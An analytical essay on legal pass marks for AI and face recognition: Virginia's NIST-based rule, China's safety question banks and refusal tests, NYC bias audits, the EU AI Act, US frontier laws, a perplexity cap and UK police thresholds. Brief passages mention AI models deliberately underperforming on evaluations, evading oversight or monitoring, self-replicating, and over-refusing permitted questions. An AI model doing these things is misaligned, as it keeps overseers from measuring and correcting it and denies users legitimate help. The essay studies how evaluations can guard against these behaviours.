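The act left approval to the Division of Purchases and Supply, the state's central purchasing office. The division could approve only technology that NIST had evaluated, and it had to obtain new NIST results from approved vendors every year. Its working rules appear in the Virginia Department of General Services' *DPS Directive* (2025), which went to police chiefs, sheriffs and campus police on June 30, 2025.

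The directive was stricter than the statute. It stated that every approved algorithm had reached 98 percent true positives on at least five datasets in NIST's one-to-one test or three in its one-to-many test. This made it harder to qualify on a single lucky result, but a supplier could still qualify on its best three datasets in the one-to-many test. If the division counted each of the eight experiments above as a dataset, an algorithm could qualify on the three that compare mugshots with mugshots and fall below 98 percent in every experiment with webcam pictures or side views.

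The directive also approved particular algorithm versions, which the statute had not clearly done. It listed idemia-010 and idemia-011, for instance, instead of approving everything Idemia sold, and required police to confirm with the vendor that they were running the version that had met the pass mark. That check could go out of date quickly. The Virginia State Police (2024) said in their report for 2022 that their system's algorithms updated automatically during routine maintenance.

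#### Why a threshold of zero allows any number of false matches

The heading of the approved list refers to one-to-many results at "R=1, T=0". R=1 means the right person has to rank first. T=0 means the software can return a candidate however low the score.

In a search for someone who has never been arrested, the software still ranks the mugshots by similarity. With no threshold to remove the top-ranked mugshot, the search produces a false positive. This happens in every search for a person outside the collection, so the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is 100 percent for every algorithm. A pass mark for tests run without a threshold therefore doesn't limit false matches.

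Suppose police run 1,000 searches for people in the database and 1,000 for people who are not in it. An algorithm that just meets the 98 percent pass mark at R=1 and T=0 puts the right person first in 980 of the searches for people in the database and the wrong person first in the other 20. It also puts the wrong person first in all 1,000 searches for people who are not in the database, so 1,020 of the 2,000 top candidates are the wrong person.

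This setting has a reasonable defence. NIST (2019) labels T=0 "investigation" because it suits searches in which a person reviews the candidates, and Virginia's model policy had to provide for a second examiner to confirm initial findings. R=1 is also demanding, since the right face in second place counts as a miss. But NIST warned in the same report that in at least 5 percent of images the right person often came first with a score too weak to distinguish true matches from false ones. A high accuracy score at T=0 can include many such cases. It shows that the right face tends to reach the examiner, but not whether the software can help the examiner recognise when the right face is absent.

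#### Why a one-to-one score does not describe a search

The other route to approval did not require any results from search tests. One-to-one tests limit false matches, because NIST reports the miss rate at a fixed false match rate, but that limit applies to a single comparison, and a police search makes a very large number of them.

If the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons, it will rarely produce a false match when it checks one traveller against one passport. At the same threshold, searching a collection of 1.6 million people produces 1.6 false matches on average. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−1.6), or about 80 percent. Search software can do better than this model by adjusting scores across the collection. A supplier could also raise the threshold, but the software would then miss more of the right people,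 and the one-to-one score doesn't show how many.

According to NIST's 2019 report, developers had to demonstrate high accuracy on the one-to-one test before they could enter the one-to-many test. Virginia allowed an algorithm to qualify for police searches on the one-to-one test alone.

Police could not tell from the list which test an algorithm had qualified on. The heading said "1:1 Verification Summary and/or 1:N Identification" and gave the measure as FNMR, the false non-match rate, which belongs to the one-to-one test. Clearview AI, Corsight AI and Innovatrics all had approved algorithms under that heading. The Virginia State Police's *Facial Recognition Technology Annual Report 2024* also mixed the two tasks. It said that any searches would have used the department's mugshot collection, which is a one-to-many task, but it linked to one-to-one NIST results.

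### How much "relevant" and "minimal" could have done

The phrase "relevant to the application" was the act's main protection against choosing a dataset that gave flattering results. A strict reading could have excluded one-to-one verification results. The act defined face recognition technology as comparing images "for the purpose of identification", and most of the uses it authorised began with a person whose name the police did not know. The budget office's summary of the first House bill had referred to "verification or identification", but by February 10 the bill's definition covered only identification. A court might have taken that change to mean verification results were not relevant.

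The argument has a weakness, because the act did not define "application" and authorised fourteen uses, and almost every NIST dataset is relevant to one of them. The uses included identifying a suspect, a dead person, a missing person or someone in lawful custody, and checking whether a person had obtained several driver's licenses under false names. Good portraits are relevant to the license checks, and mugshots are relevant to identifying people in custody. Even a one-to-one comparison is useful when an officer checks whether a detained man is who he claims to be.

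The phrase could have had much effect only if the state had approved algorithms for one use at a time. An algorithm with good mugshot results could then have qualified for custody cases but not for images from a shop's security camera. Instead, the division approved each algorithm for all authorised uses and advised police to find the best one for their own "use cases". This left each department to judge relevance, and most have nobody who can interpret a NIST report card.

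Even a strict reading of the act would have left a gap, because NIST's one-to-many list had no dataset of ordinary street footage. A supplier could argue that the webcam pictures were the closest substitute, while an opponent could argue that no algorithm could qualify for this use because no relevant dataset existed. The act had no rule for choosing between these arguments.

The word "minimal" was even vaguer. Suppose an algorithm finds 99.5 percent of white men and 98.5 percent of Black women. The true positive rates differ by only one percentage point, but the algorithm misses Black women three times as often, at 1.5 percent compared with 0.5 percent. The act did not specify whether to subtract the rates or divide them. It also did not specify whether false matches counted, although a false match is the error that can lead police to an innocent person. The directive also used "minimal"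 without setting a numerical limit.

The act also did not require an algorithm to meet both conditions on the same dataset. A supplier could have shown 98 percent on one set of photographs and small demographic differences on another. The list of characteristics omitted age, so a large difference between young and old people would not have counted.

### The arguments for and against the rule

Supporters compared the rule with the previous situation in Virginia, when local police were banned from using face recognition and no specific law covered the State Police. Surovell described the State Police's position as "wide open, except for the Constitution". The act prohibited real-time tracking of identified people in public spaces and required public reports. It kept matches out of affidavits for search and arrest warrants, so police needed other evidence, but let defendants use a match to show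 their innocence. An operator who searched for an unauthorised reason committed a misdemeanor. These protections did not depend on the accuracy score, and they are probably the stronger part of the supporters' case.

They also trusted NIST. The Security Industry Association said that Virginia would be the first state to require a NIST evaluation for police face recognition, and called the test the world standard. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged the governor to sign the bill and called the benchmark requirement "extremely prudent". The case for independent testing is strong, but the association acknowledged that NIST had not set up its programme to establish or certify an accuracy standard. Virginia therefore had to decide which of NIST's published measurements were good enough for police work.

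The association expected the test to improve, because Congress had just told NIST to include more varied demographics and environments. Under Virginia's wording, better tests could not have made the numerical requirement stricter. If NIST added difficult night-time images, an algorithm that failed on them would still qualify on its old mugshot score, and adding an easy set might let more algorithms qualify.

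There was little evidence from actual police work. Christian Quinn, a retired police major who had led an analysis unit in Northern Virginia, told a committee that police had used the technology in thousands of cases with "no misidentifications or negative outcomes". He also described a case in which it helped clear a man in jail. His experience shows that a search can be useful, but police learn of a misidentification only if somebody later discovers it, so the absence of known errors doesn't establish how often searches misidentified people.

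Critics said NIST's conditions were too far from real searches. The ACLU of Virginia (2022) argued that nobody knew how the algorithms performed on the vast databases available to police or on people of different races, genders and ages. The objection about database size is the stronger one. NIST's largest search covered 12 million people, while critics quoted in Fairfax Connection's *Privacy Advocates Urge Veto* feared searches of billions of images from social media. ID Tech Wire reports that NIST's 2024 results show how both error rates change as the collection grows, so a score from 12 million people may not hold for a much larger collection.

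The second half is overstated. NIST had already measured demographic differences on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. But the photographs came from the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI, and included no surveillance video or images scraped from social media. Much more was known about demographic differences in official photographs than in the pictures that detectives often have.

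Few critics seem to have noticed the joining word. One who did was Dacey Gilligan, then a law student, whose article *Virginia's Facial Recognition Technology Bill Gives Local Law Enforcement Too Much Leeway*, in Georgetown Law Technology Review, correctly read the bill as requiring 98 percent on at least one set of data. She also warned that a 98 percent requirement could still allow many misidentifications, and calculated that an error rate of 0.1 percent would expose eight people a month in Florida to wrongful investigation. The warning is sound, but the pass mark is even less informative about this risk than she suggested, because it measures how often the software finds the right person, and the number of wrongful investigations can't be calculated from that.

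### Almost no recorded use

The act required the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services to study the data that police published and to report by November 2025, including on accuracy across demographic groups. In May 2025, the department found that no police department had reported using face recognition in 2023 or 2024. Its *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies 2025 Report* (2025) therefore contains no analysis of searches and no recommendations.

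The department then asked 199 local and campus police departments why. It received 164 responses and discarded ten as unusable. Of the remaining 154 departments, 151 said they had not used face recognition in those two years. Two of the other three had withheld their data to protect ongoing investigations, and the third did not know it had to report. There may have been somewhat more use than the figures show, because the departments were describing their own conduct, 35 did not answer, and the survey did not cover sheriffs' offices.

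The most common reasons for not using face recognition were a lack of money, never having considered the technology, a lack of staff and a belief that it would not help with the department's usual cases. Fewer departments cited the state's policy and reporting requirements. The report's summary does not list the 98 percent pass mark among the reasons, so there is little sign that it kept police from using face recognition.

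The State Police offer no additional experience to draw on. Leftwich told the House in March 2022 that the State Police were already using face recognition, but the department reported no searches for 2022 or 2024, and it stopped using its system in March 2024.

The rule's effect on accuracy is therefore unknown. Nobody can compare the error rates of approved and unapproved algorithms in Virginia, or check whether those that qualified on mugshots did badly on security footage. Courts had few chances to decide what "relevant" or "minimal" meant. Virginia's example shows how much the wording permitted, but provides no evidence that it harmed anyone.

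### The law since July 1, 2026

The act expired on schedule, and the 2026 Legislative Update lists no replacement among that year's new laws. The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty* shows that the 2021 text is in force again for campus police. They may not buy or deploy face recognition unless a statute expressly authorises it and requires them to keep the technology under their exclusive control. The 2022 act had replaced an almost identical ban for local police, so its expiry should have restored that ban too.

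The 2021 ban never applied to the State Police. The 2022 act created their section of the Code of Virginia, so there was no earlier version to replace it when it expired. The expiry removed the 98 percent rule, the list of authorised uses, the reporting duty and the prohibition on real-time tracking. Unless another law applies, the State Police are again subject only to the general limits that Surovell complained about in 2022.

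## Test scores in other AI laws and proposals

Virginia's law sets a pass mark but leaves most of the test unspecified. China's standard for chatbots and other generative AI also sets pass marks, along with minimum numbers of questions and rules for sampling them, but each company writes its own questions. New York City requires a test but sets no pass mark. The European Union and the American states that regulate the most advanced models mostly let companies choose both the test and the score.

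### China's question banks

A company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of shaping public opinion must file it with the authorities. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, set out the safety assessment that accompanies the filing. Its successor, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025 and kept almost all of its numbers. The new standard is *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China.

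The provider builds a bank of questions that might provoke harmful answers. The questions must cover 31 risks, from inciting people to overthrow the socialist system to age discrimination and invasion of privacy, in every language and format the service supports. The provider then draws a random sample, puts it to the model and counts the answers that show none of the 31 risks. The provider also uses two smaller banks to test whether the model refuses the right questions.

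| What the provider tests | Minimum bank | Minimum random sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, judged by people | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Answers, judged by software | The same bank | 1,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |
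| Training data, judged by people | None | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, judged by software | None | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

A model must meet all of the requirements, so one that scores 97 percent when people judge its answers but 88 percent when software does would fail. Virginia's clause had no pair of opposing tests like the two refusal tests here, which work well together because a model that refused every question would pass one and fail the other.

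The conditions are looser than they look. Seventeen of the risks, the political ones and those involving discrimination, need at least 50 questions each, and the other fourteen need at least 20. These minimums total 1,130 questions, which leaves 870 for the provider to distribute as it likes. The sample is drawn at random from the whole bank, and no risk has its own pass mark.

Suppose a provider writes only the minimum of 20 questions for each of the seven risks that concern other people's rights, which include defamation, invasion of privacy and harm to someone's physical or mental health. Its model answers all 140 of these unacceptably and the other 1,860 safely, so it scores 93 percent on the full bank. In a random sample of 1,000 questions, it would give about 70 bad answers on average, well under the limit of 100, and would almost certainly pass. The requirement that the bank be "representative"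 gives an official some basis for objecting, but it doesn't set a proportion for each risk.

The provider writes the questions and must update the question banks at least monthly. Under TC260's document, it may also draw the sample and judge the answers itself, or hire an outside assessor to do so. The company's legal representative and the managers responsible for the safety and legal parts of the assessment must sign an in-house report. Neither document's test method requires the provider to report the first sample it draws. Regulators can partly offset this by asking their own questions. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials of the Cyberspace Administration of China were doing so before they approved models.

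The numbers also differ in legal force. In the 2025 standard, the 90 percent pass rate is in the main text, but the sizes of the banks and samples and the 95 and 5 percent refusal rates are in an appendix marked "for reference". The letters GB/T mean that the standard is a recommended one. The 2024 document put the bank sizes in sentences with "should", and failing a "should" provision did not affect the overall conclusion. A provider that missed a mandatory provision could still submit a report that the requirements were "partially met", with a plan for meeting the rest. How strict the pass marks are in practice therefore depends on what the filing authority accepts.

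The standard is clearer than most about which version of a system to test. The test covers what the model itself produces, before any other processing, so a company can't pass by relying on a filter that removes bad answers. Companies also need a procedure for repeating the assessment after important updates, but they decide which updates are important.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that employers use to score, rank or screen job candidates. Since July 5, 2023, an employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The law specifies which metric the audit must use but sets no passing score.

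The metric is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group selected most often. If the software advances 400 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the whole sample's median instead of the selection rate. The summary must include ratios for sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, such as Asian women.

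Under guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is generally evidence of discrimination. Local Law 144 did not adopt that threshold, so the employer in this example, which publishes a ratio of 0.75, may keep using the tool. A rejected candidate could still use the figure in a lawsuit under ordinary discrimination law. Publishing every group's ratio prevents one form of best-case selection, because the employer can't report only the groups with good results. However, the auditor may leave out the ratio of a group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data.

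The choice of data leaves more room for discretion. The city's rules distinguish historical data, which come from employers' actual use of the tool, from test data, which come from anywhere else. Historical data are the default, but an auditor may use test data when there are too few historical records for a "statistically significant" audit. The published summary must then explain why test data were used and where they came from. The rules don't set a minimum number of records.

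Historical data can also hide a problem, because the rules allow several employers to share an audit. Suppose the employer above pools its records with nine others of the same size, and at each of those the tool advances 40 percent of men and 40 percent of women. Across all ten, it advances 4,000 of 10,000 men and 3,900 of 10,000 women, so the impact ratio is 0.975. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. This employer contributed its data, so it can publish a ratio of 0.975 even though the tool's ratio at its own company is 0.75.

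In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to candidates from 13. The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its software influences decisions enough to be covered, and those that decide it doesn't need not publish anything. Nearly all the published audits had impact ratios above 0.8. That may mean the tools were fair, or that employers with worse figures concluded that the law did not apply to them.

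The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in a December 2025 report. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. When the auditors called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about hiring software, three-quarters of the calls did not reach the right place. Candidates rarely know that software rejected them, so complaints were likely to be a weak way to find violations. The fines are also small, at up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, although each day of use can count as a separate violation.

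### The EU's "appropriate" accuracy

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "appropriately" accurate and lets providers declare their own metrics, but other articles narrow that freedom. Under Article 9, a provider must test the system before selling it, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it defined beforehand. The provider therefore can't test on ten metrics and then choose which one counts, though it can still run informal trials before it sets the metrics and thresholds.

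Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people. Once these duties apply, the supplier of the photo software in the first example would have to warn buyers that darkness makes it less accurate. It is less certain whether the supplier would have to print the 81 percent figure.

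When the law sets no required score, a bank or hospital buying a system still has to decide what is good enough. *VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard that the French bank BNP Paribas uses to review language models. The dashboard builds on COMPL-AI, an independent interpretation of the Act by ETH Zurich, the research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI. COMPL-AI divides the Act's principles into 18 technical requirements, 12 of which current benchmarks can measure. For others, such as explainability, the bank uses human reviewers or written declarations.

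The dashboard sorts scores into bands with limits at 0.40 and 0.70, which Quériaux and colleagues call policy choices, not properties of the Act. When a test is small, a few answers can move a score from one band to another. In one review at the bank, a model's score of 0.50 for disclosing that it was an AI was based on ten answers. If each answer counted equally, two more good answers would have raised the score to 0.70.

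The dashboard also summarizes the results as a weighted average that gives 35 percent to resistance to cyberattacks, 25 percent to toxicity and 20 percent each to privacy and robustness. A model that scored 0.30 on cyberattacks and a perfect 1.00 on the rest would get 75.5 out of 100. The designers intended the figure to help users navigate the results, not to decide whether to approve a model, but a busy manager could easily use it for that.

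#### General-purpose models

The Act is more specific about which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk. The presumption in Article 51 applies to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that level. Annex XIII lists seven criteria for doing so, including the number of parameters, the size of the training data, the computing power used, and results on benchmarks and other evaluations. It names no benchmark and doesn't weight the criteria. Its only numerical threshold is for business users, where a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

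A provider whose model exceeds the compute limit has to notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. Poor benchmark results would help that argument. The Commission can reject it, and can also change the compute limit and add benchmarks without a new act of parliament.

Models with systemic risk then need evaluations under "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The Commission published a more detailed Code of Practice in July 2025, which companies may sign to show that they comply. Under the Code, each company defines its own risk levels in terms of measurable capabilities and decides in advance which levels it will accept. The Code requires evaluators to try hard to bring out what a model can do, and to guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. These requirements address the provider's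 interest in a low score better than a pass mark would. The Code also requires outside evaluators in many cases, but exempts a company that has searched and found nobody suitable.

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bench-2-CoP* that existing benchmarks would be a poor basis for these evaluations. They had language models classify 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by the capability or tendency in the Code's taxonomy that each question tested, after checking this method against human judgments on a sample of 597 questions. On average, 61.6 percent of a benchmark's relevant questions tested the tendency to make things up, and 31.2 percent tested for unreliable performance. None of the questions tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate itself or do AI research on its own.

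The zero is partly a result of how Prandi and colleagues chose the benchmarks. All six consist of questions with a known answer, and two of them, MMLU (general knowledge) and BBQ (social bias), supply 89 percent of the questions. The researchers left out coding benchmarks and the SecureBio tests, although their survey found that OpenAI and Anthropic used those SecureBio tests. Exam questions are unlikely to show whether a model can copy itself to another server, and the Code also calls for practical tasks and attacks by experts. Still, if a law had required a high or low score on "widely used benchmarks", the scores would have measured almost nothing about the risks that the EU's rules for these models are meant to control.

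### Frontier AI laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could cause a catastrophe. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments, the results and the role of any outside evaluators.

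The law sets no minimum for any of these thresholds. A developer could set its limit for help with biological weapons at 60 percent on one test or at 90 percent on another, and either would comply. The law does impose a penalty of up to $1 million on a developer that breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. A company that commits to a specific number therefore takes on a legal risk that a vaguer competitor avoids, which may encourage companies to leave numbers out of their frameworks.

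New York's RAISE Act, whose duties begin on January 1, 2027, now works in much the same way. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required developers to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the prohibition and brought the law close to California's, but neither version set a test score.

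*The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the newsletter Transformer, compares three proposals in the US Congress that would give a federal regulator more control. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. All three appear to let the regulator set any pass mark. None had become law by December 4, 2026.

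The proposals would give test results different legal effects. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. As in Virginia, release would depend on the evaluation, and officials could change the conditions. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it would be harder for a developer to know in advance what result might lead to a block. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators might see the unfavourable results as well, which could reduce best-case selection more than any wording in the law. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

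### Perplexity as a limit on AI progress

The SAFE AI draft would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which would require a way to measure them. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki suggested perplexity as a measure AI companies could use voluntarily. He argued that developers should use it to compare their models and include it in shared safety standards. They would agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

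Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Language models read text in small pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words, and give a probability to every possible next token. If the model gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N), and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a loss of 2.08 and a perplexity of 8, the same as picking at random from eight options each time. Better models have lower perplexity. The limit would set a minimum perplexity, so a company that wanted to keep training would prefer its model to look worse.

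The number has practical advantages. It is continuous, so it keeps changing even after models answer every question on an ordinary exam correctly. It also reflects better algorithms, which a limit on computing power misses. But it applies to a model just after pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results on tasks such as writing code, and perplexity doesn't measure what that adds.

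Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own figures, but described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives his examples in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss, yet scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

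Kaplan also objected that a company could easily evade the limit by changing its training so that the loss looked worse but the model was just as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) had given an extreme example two days earlier in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produces the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite, because it gives zero probability to tokens that occur and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

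A developer could also raise a model's perplexity in a way that is harder to notice. Suppose the model with a perplexity of 8 still assigns a probability of one in eight to 99 percent of tokens, but its developer trains it to assign the other 1 percent, all rare symbols, a probability of one in a trillion. Its average loss rises from 2.08 to 2.33 and its perplexity from 8 to 10.3.

Companies could also get different numbers without trying to cheat. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that scores depend on the data and on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and for each the logarithms add up to a total loss of 2,000. If one model's tokenizer divides the passage into 1,000 tokens, its loss per token is 2.0 and its perplexity is 7.4. If the other's divides it into 1,250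 tokens, its loss per token is 1.6 and its perplexity is 5.0. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared dataset.

Later training is harder to account for. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's perplexity might not have stopped either model. Kaplan also objects that such a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. According to 凤凰网, he would also track the overall capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research.

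Larsen and colleagues accept most of these criticisms and still favour a limit. They expect that competent auditors who could read the training code and data would notice the worst manipulation, and that developers could amend the standard as problems appeared. They also note that Pachocki did not specify who would judge compliance. This seems to be the most important omission, because somebody has to decide whether a developer is gaming perplexity or changing a training method for good reasons, and there may be no clear line between the two.

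### How the rules compare, and why few contain a score

The table applies the eight elements of a compliance clause to these instruments. It omits the three federal proposals, which would leave most of the elements to a regulator.

| Element | China's GB/T 45654-2025 | New York City | EU, high-risk systems | EU, general-purpose models | California and New York State | Perplexity proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
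| Test | Provider's own question banks | Independent bias audit | Provider's choice | No named benchmark | Developer's choice | Text prediction |
| Edition | Monthly updates | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Conditions | 31 risks, all languages and formats | Sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations | Intended purpose | Open | Catastrophic risks | Text not yet chosen |
| Joining word | "All" tests | Every ratio published | Open | Compute alone is enough for the presumption | Open | Open |
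| Metric | Safe answers and refusals | Impact ratio | Provider's choice | Training operations, plus six other criteria | Developer's choice | Perplexity, plus other measures |
| Pass mark or limit | 90%, 95% and 5% | None | "Appropriate" | 10^25 operations | None for capabilities | Not yet set |
| Version | Unfiltered model | Open | The system on sale | Each model | New or substantially changed models | Model after pretraining |
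| Date | After important updates | Within the past year | Before sale | Notice within two weeks | At release | Open |

Lawmakers most often say they leave out test scores because AI changes quickly. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier and stricter bill in September 2024, he wrote that "adaptability is critical" for such a young technology. The experts he then convened advised that the state should be able to replace a metric as well as update its value. Under SB 53, a state department accordingly recommends changes to the law's definitions every year, and the EU gave the Commission similar powers over the compute limit.

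Another reason in the EU is the range of products covered. Article 15 of the Act, on accuracy, applies to software that marks exams, screens job applicants and helps run power grids, and 98 percent accuracy could be excellent for one use and dangerous for another. European product laws therefore usually state a general requirement and leave the figures to standards, and products that meet those standards can then be presumed to comply with the law. Article 15 also directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, which acknowledges that the measurements are immature.

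New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection says in its guidance that employers don't have to take any particular action based on audit results, but reminds them that federal, state and city laws already prohibit discrimination. A pass mark of 0.8 might have weakened this protection if employers had treated a score of 0.81 as proof that a tool was lawful.

These are reasonable arguments against a fixed score, but lawmakers have fixed other numbers, such as 10^25 or 10^26 training operations and $500 million in revenue. Companies can't change those figures by choosing a different benchmark, and officials can check them without running a model. The computing thresholds can still become outdated, because better algorithms let developers achieve more with fewer operations. If a future model matched today's most advanced systems after fewer than 10^26 training operations, it would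 fall below California's threshold.

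## How settings, versions and repeated attempts change a score

Even if a law names the test and the dataset, the score also depends on the operating threshold, the instructions and tools that a language model receives, the number of attempts it gets and the version of the product tested. A company that controls these choices can pick the combination that scores best without changing any test questions or photographs.

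### The operating threshold

A lower threshold finds more of the right people but produces more false matches, because the similarity scores of true and false matches overlap when a picture is poor or two people look alike.

British police have argued over this trade-off for two years. All forces can use Cognitec's algorithm to search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database, and they run around 25,000 searches a month. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested that algorithm with the same number of searches as in its Idemia test. The last two columns show the groups with the highest and lowest false positive rates.

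| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate | False positive rate, Black women | False positive rate, white men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 8.4% |

Under a 98 percent pass mark like Virginia's, this algorithm fails at a setting of 0.85 and passes at 0.80. The lower setting finds 1.6 percentage points more of the right people but produces more than ten times as many false matches. The figure for Black women comes from 60 volunteers and has a standard error of 2.6 points, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

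A rule that required 98 percent for only one group could be met even at the 0.90 setting, where the algorithm found 99.0 percent of Asian men but only 83.0 percent of Black men. Requiring 98 percent true positives for every group would make things worse unless the rule also limited false positives. At 0.80 the algorithm found 97.9 percent of people aged 12 to 20, narrowly failing the requirement. At 0.75 it meets the requirement for every group, but more than a third of searches for Black women who are not in the database return somebody else.

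The result also depends on how a rule compares groups. When the laboratory spread its searches evenly across six groups and applied no threshold, Black women made up 20 percent of the top-ranked wrong candidates and white men 13 percent. At a threshold of 0.70, the shares were 37 and 4 percent, but fewer people in both groups were wrongly put forward because only 34 percent of searches returned anyone. Per 100 searches, the number of Black women wrongly put forward fell from 20 to about 13, and the number of white men from 13 to about one. A rule based only on the ratio between groups would still favour having no threshold, because the shares look much less fair with one.

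Even the overall false positive rate depends on whom the police search for. With the same algorithm and the same threshold of 0.70, the rate would drop from 34 percent to 13 percent if the searches matched the mix of people whom police arrest, most of them white men.

### The dispute over the police setting

The setting that police use became only partly public. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The council reversed the decision a month later, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches returning a possible match had fallen from 56 to 14 percent.

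The forces' concern was reasonable, because a missed match can leave a violent offender unidentified. But the size of the fall is hard to explain as a loss of correct matches. In the laboratory, applying a threshold of 0.90 removed about 8 percent of the right answers, whereas the police lost three-quarters of their results. Unless the council set a threshold well above 0.90, either many of the lost candidates were wrong or police images score far below the laboratory's. Both explanations are plausible. The laboratory's volunteers posed for sharp pictures, and the photographers retook most of the blurred ones.

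Police also relied on human checks. Wilding and Boffey write that the council's documents recorded no reports of wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. A year later the police inspectorate found weaknesses in those checks. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence, and in a few cases officers relied on it too heavily. Some users had searched with blurred images or pictures of several people.

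The Home Office has not disclosed the current threshold, but its *Summary* (2025) states that at the police's operational setting the algorithm returns the right person in over 99 percent of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, only thresholds of about 0.80 or lower reach that figure. At those thresholds, the false positive rate for Black women is 9.9 percent or more. The summary describes this as bias "in a limited set of circumstances" and gives no number. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face comparison software, cites the inspection's finding that 74 percent of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 returned at least one possible match. This figure may not cover exactly the same searches as the council's figures, but it doesn't suggest that police went back to the strict setting.

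Outsiders could not challenge the choice while they lacked the results. In *Biometrics*, Hanson (2025), a Home Office minister, told Parliament that ministers learned of the bias in October 2024 and that the department received the final report in April 2025. The ICO, the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only about a week before publishing its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) on December 5, and said it was disappointed not to have been told earlier. The APCC, the association of elected police and crime commissioners, concluded in a statement that police had deployed the technology "without adequate safeguards in place".

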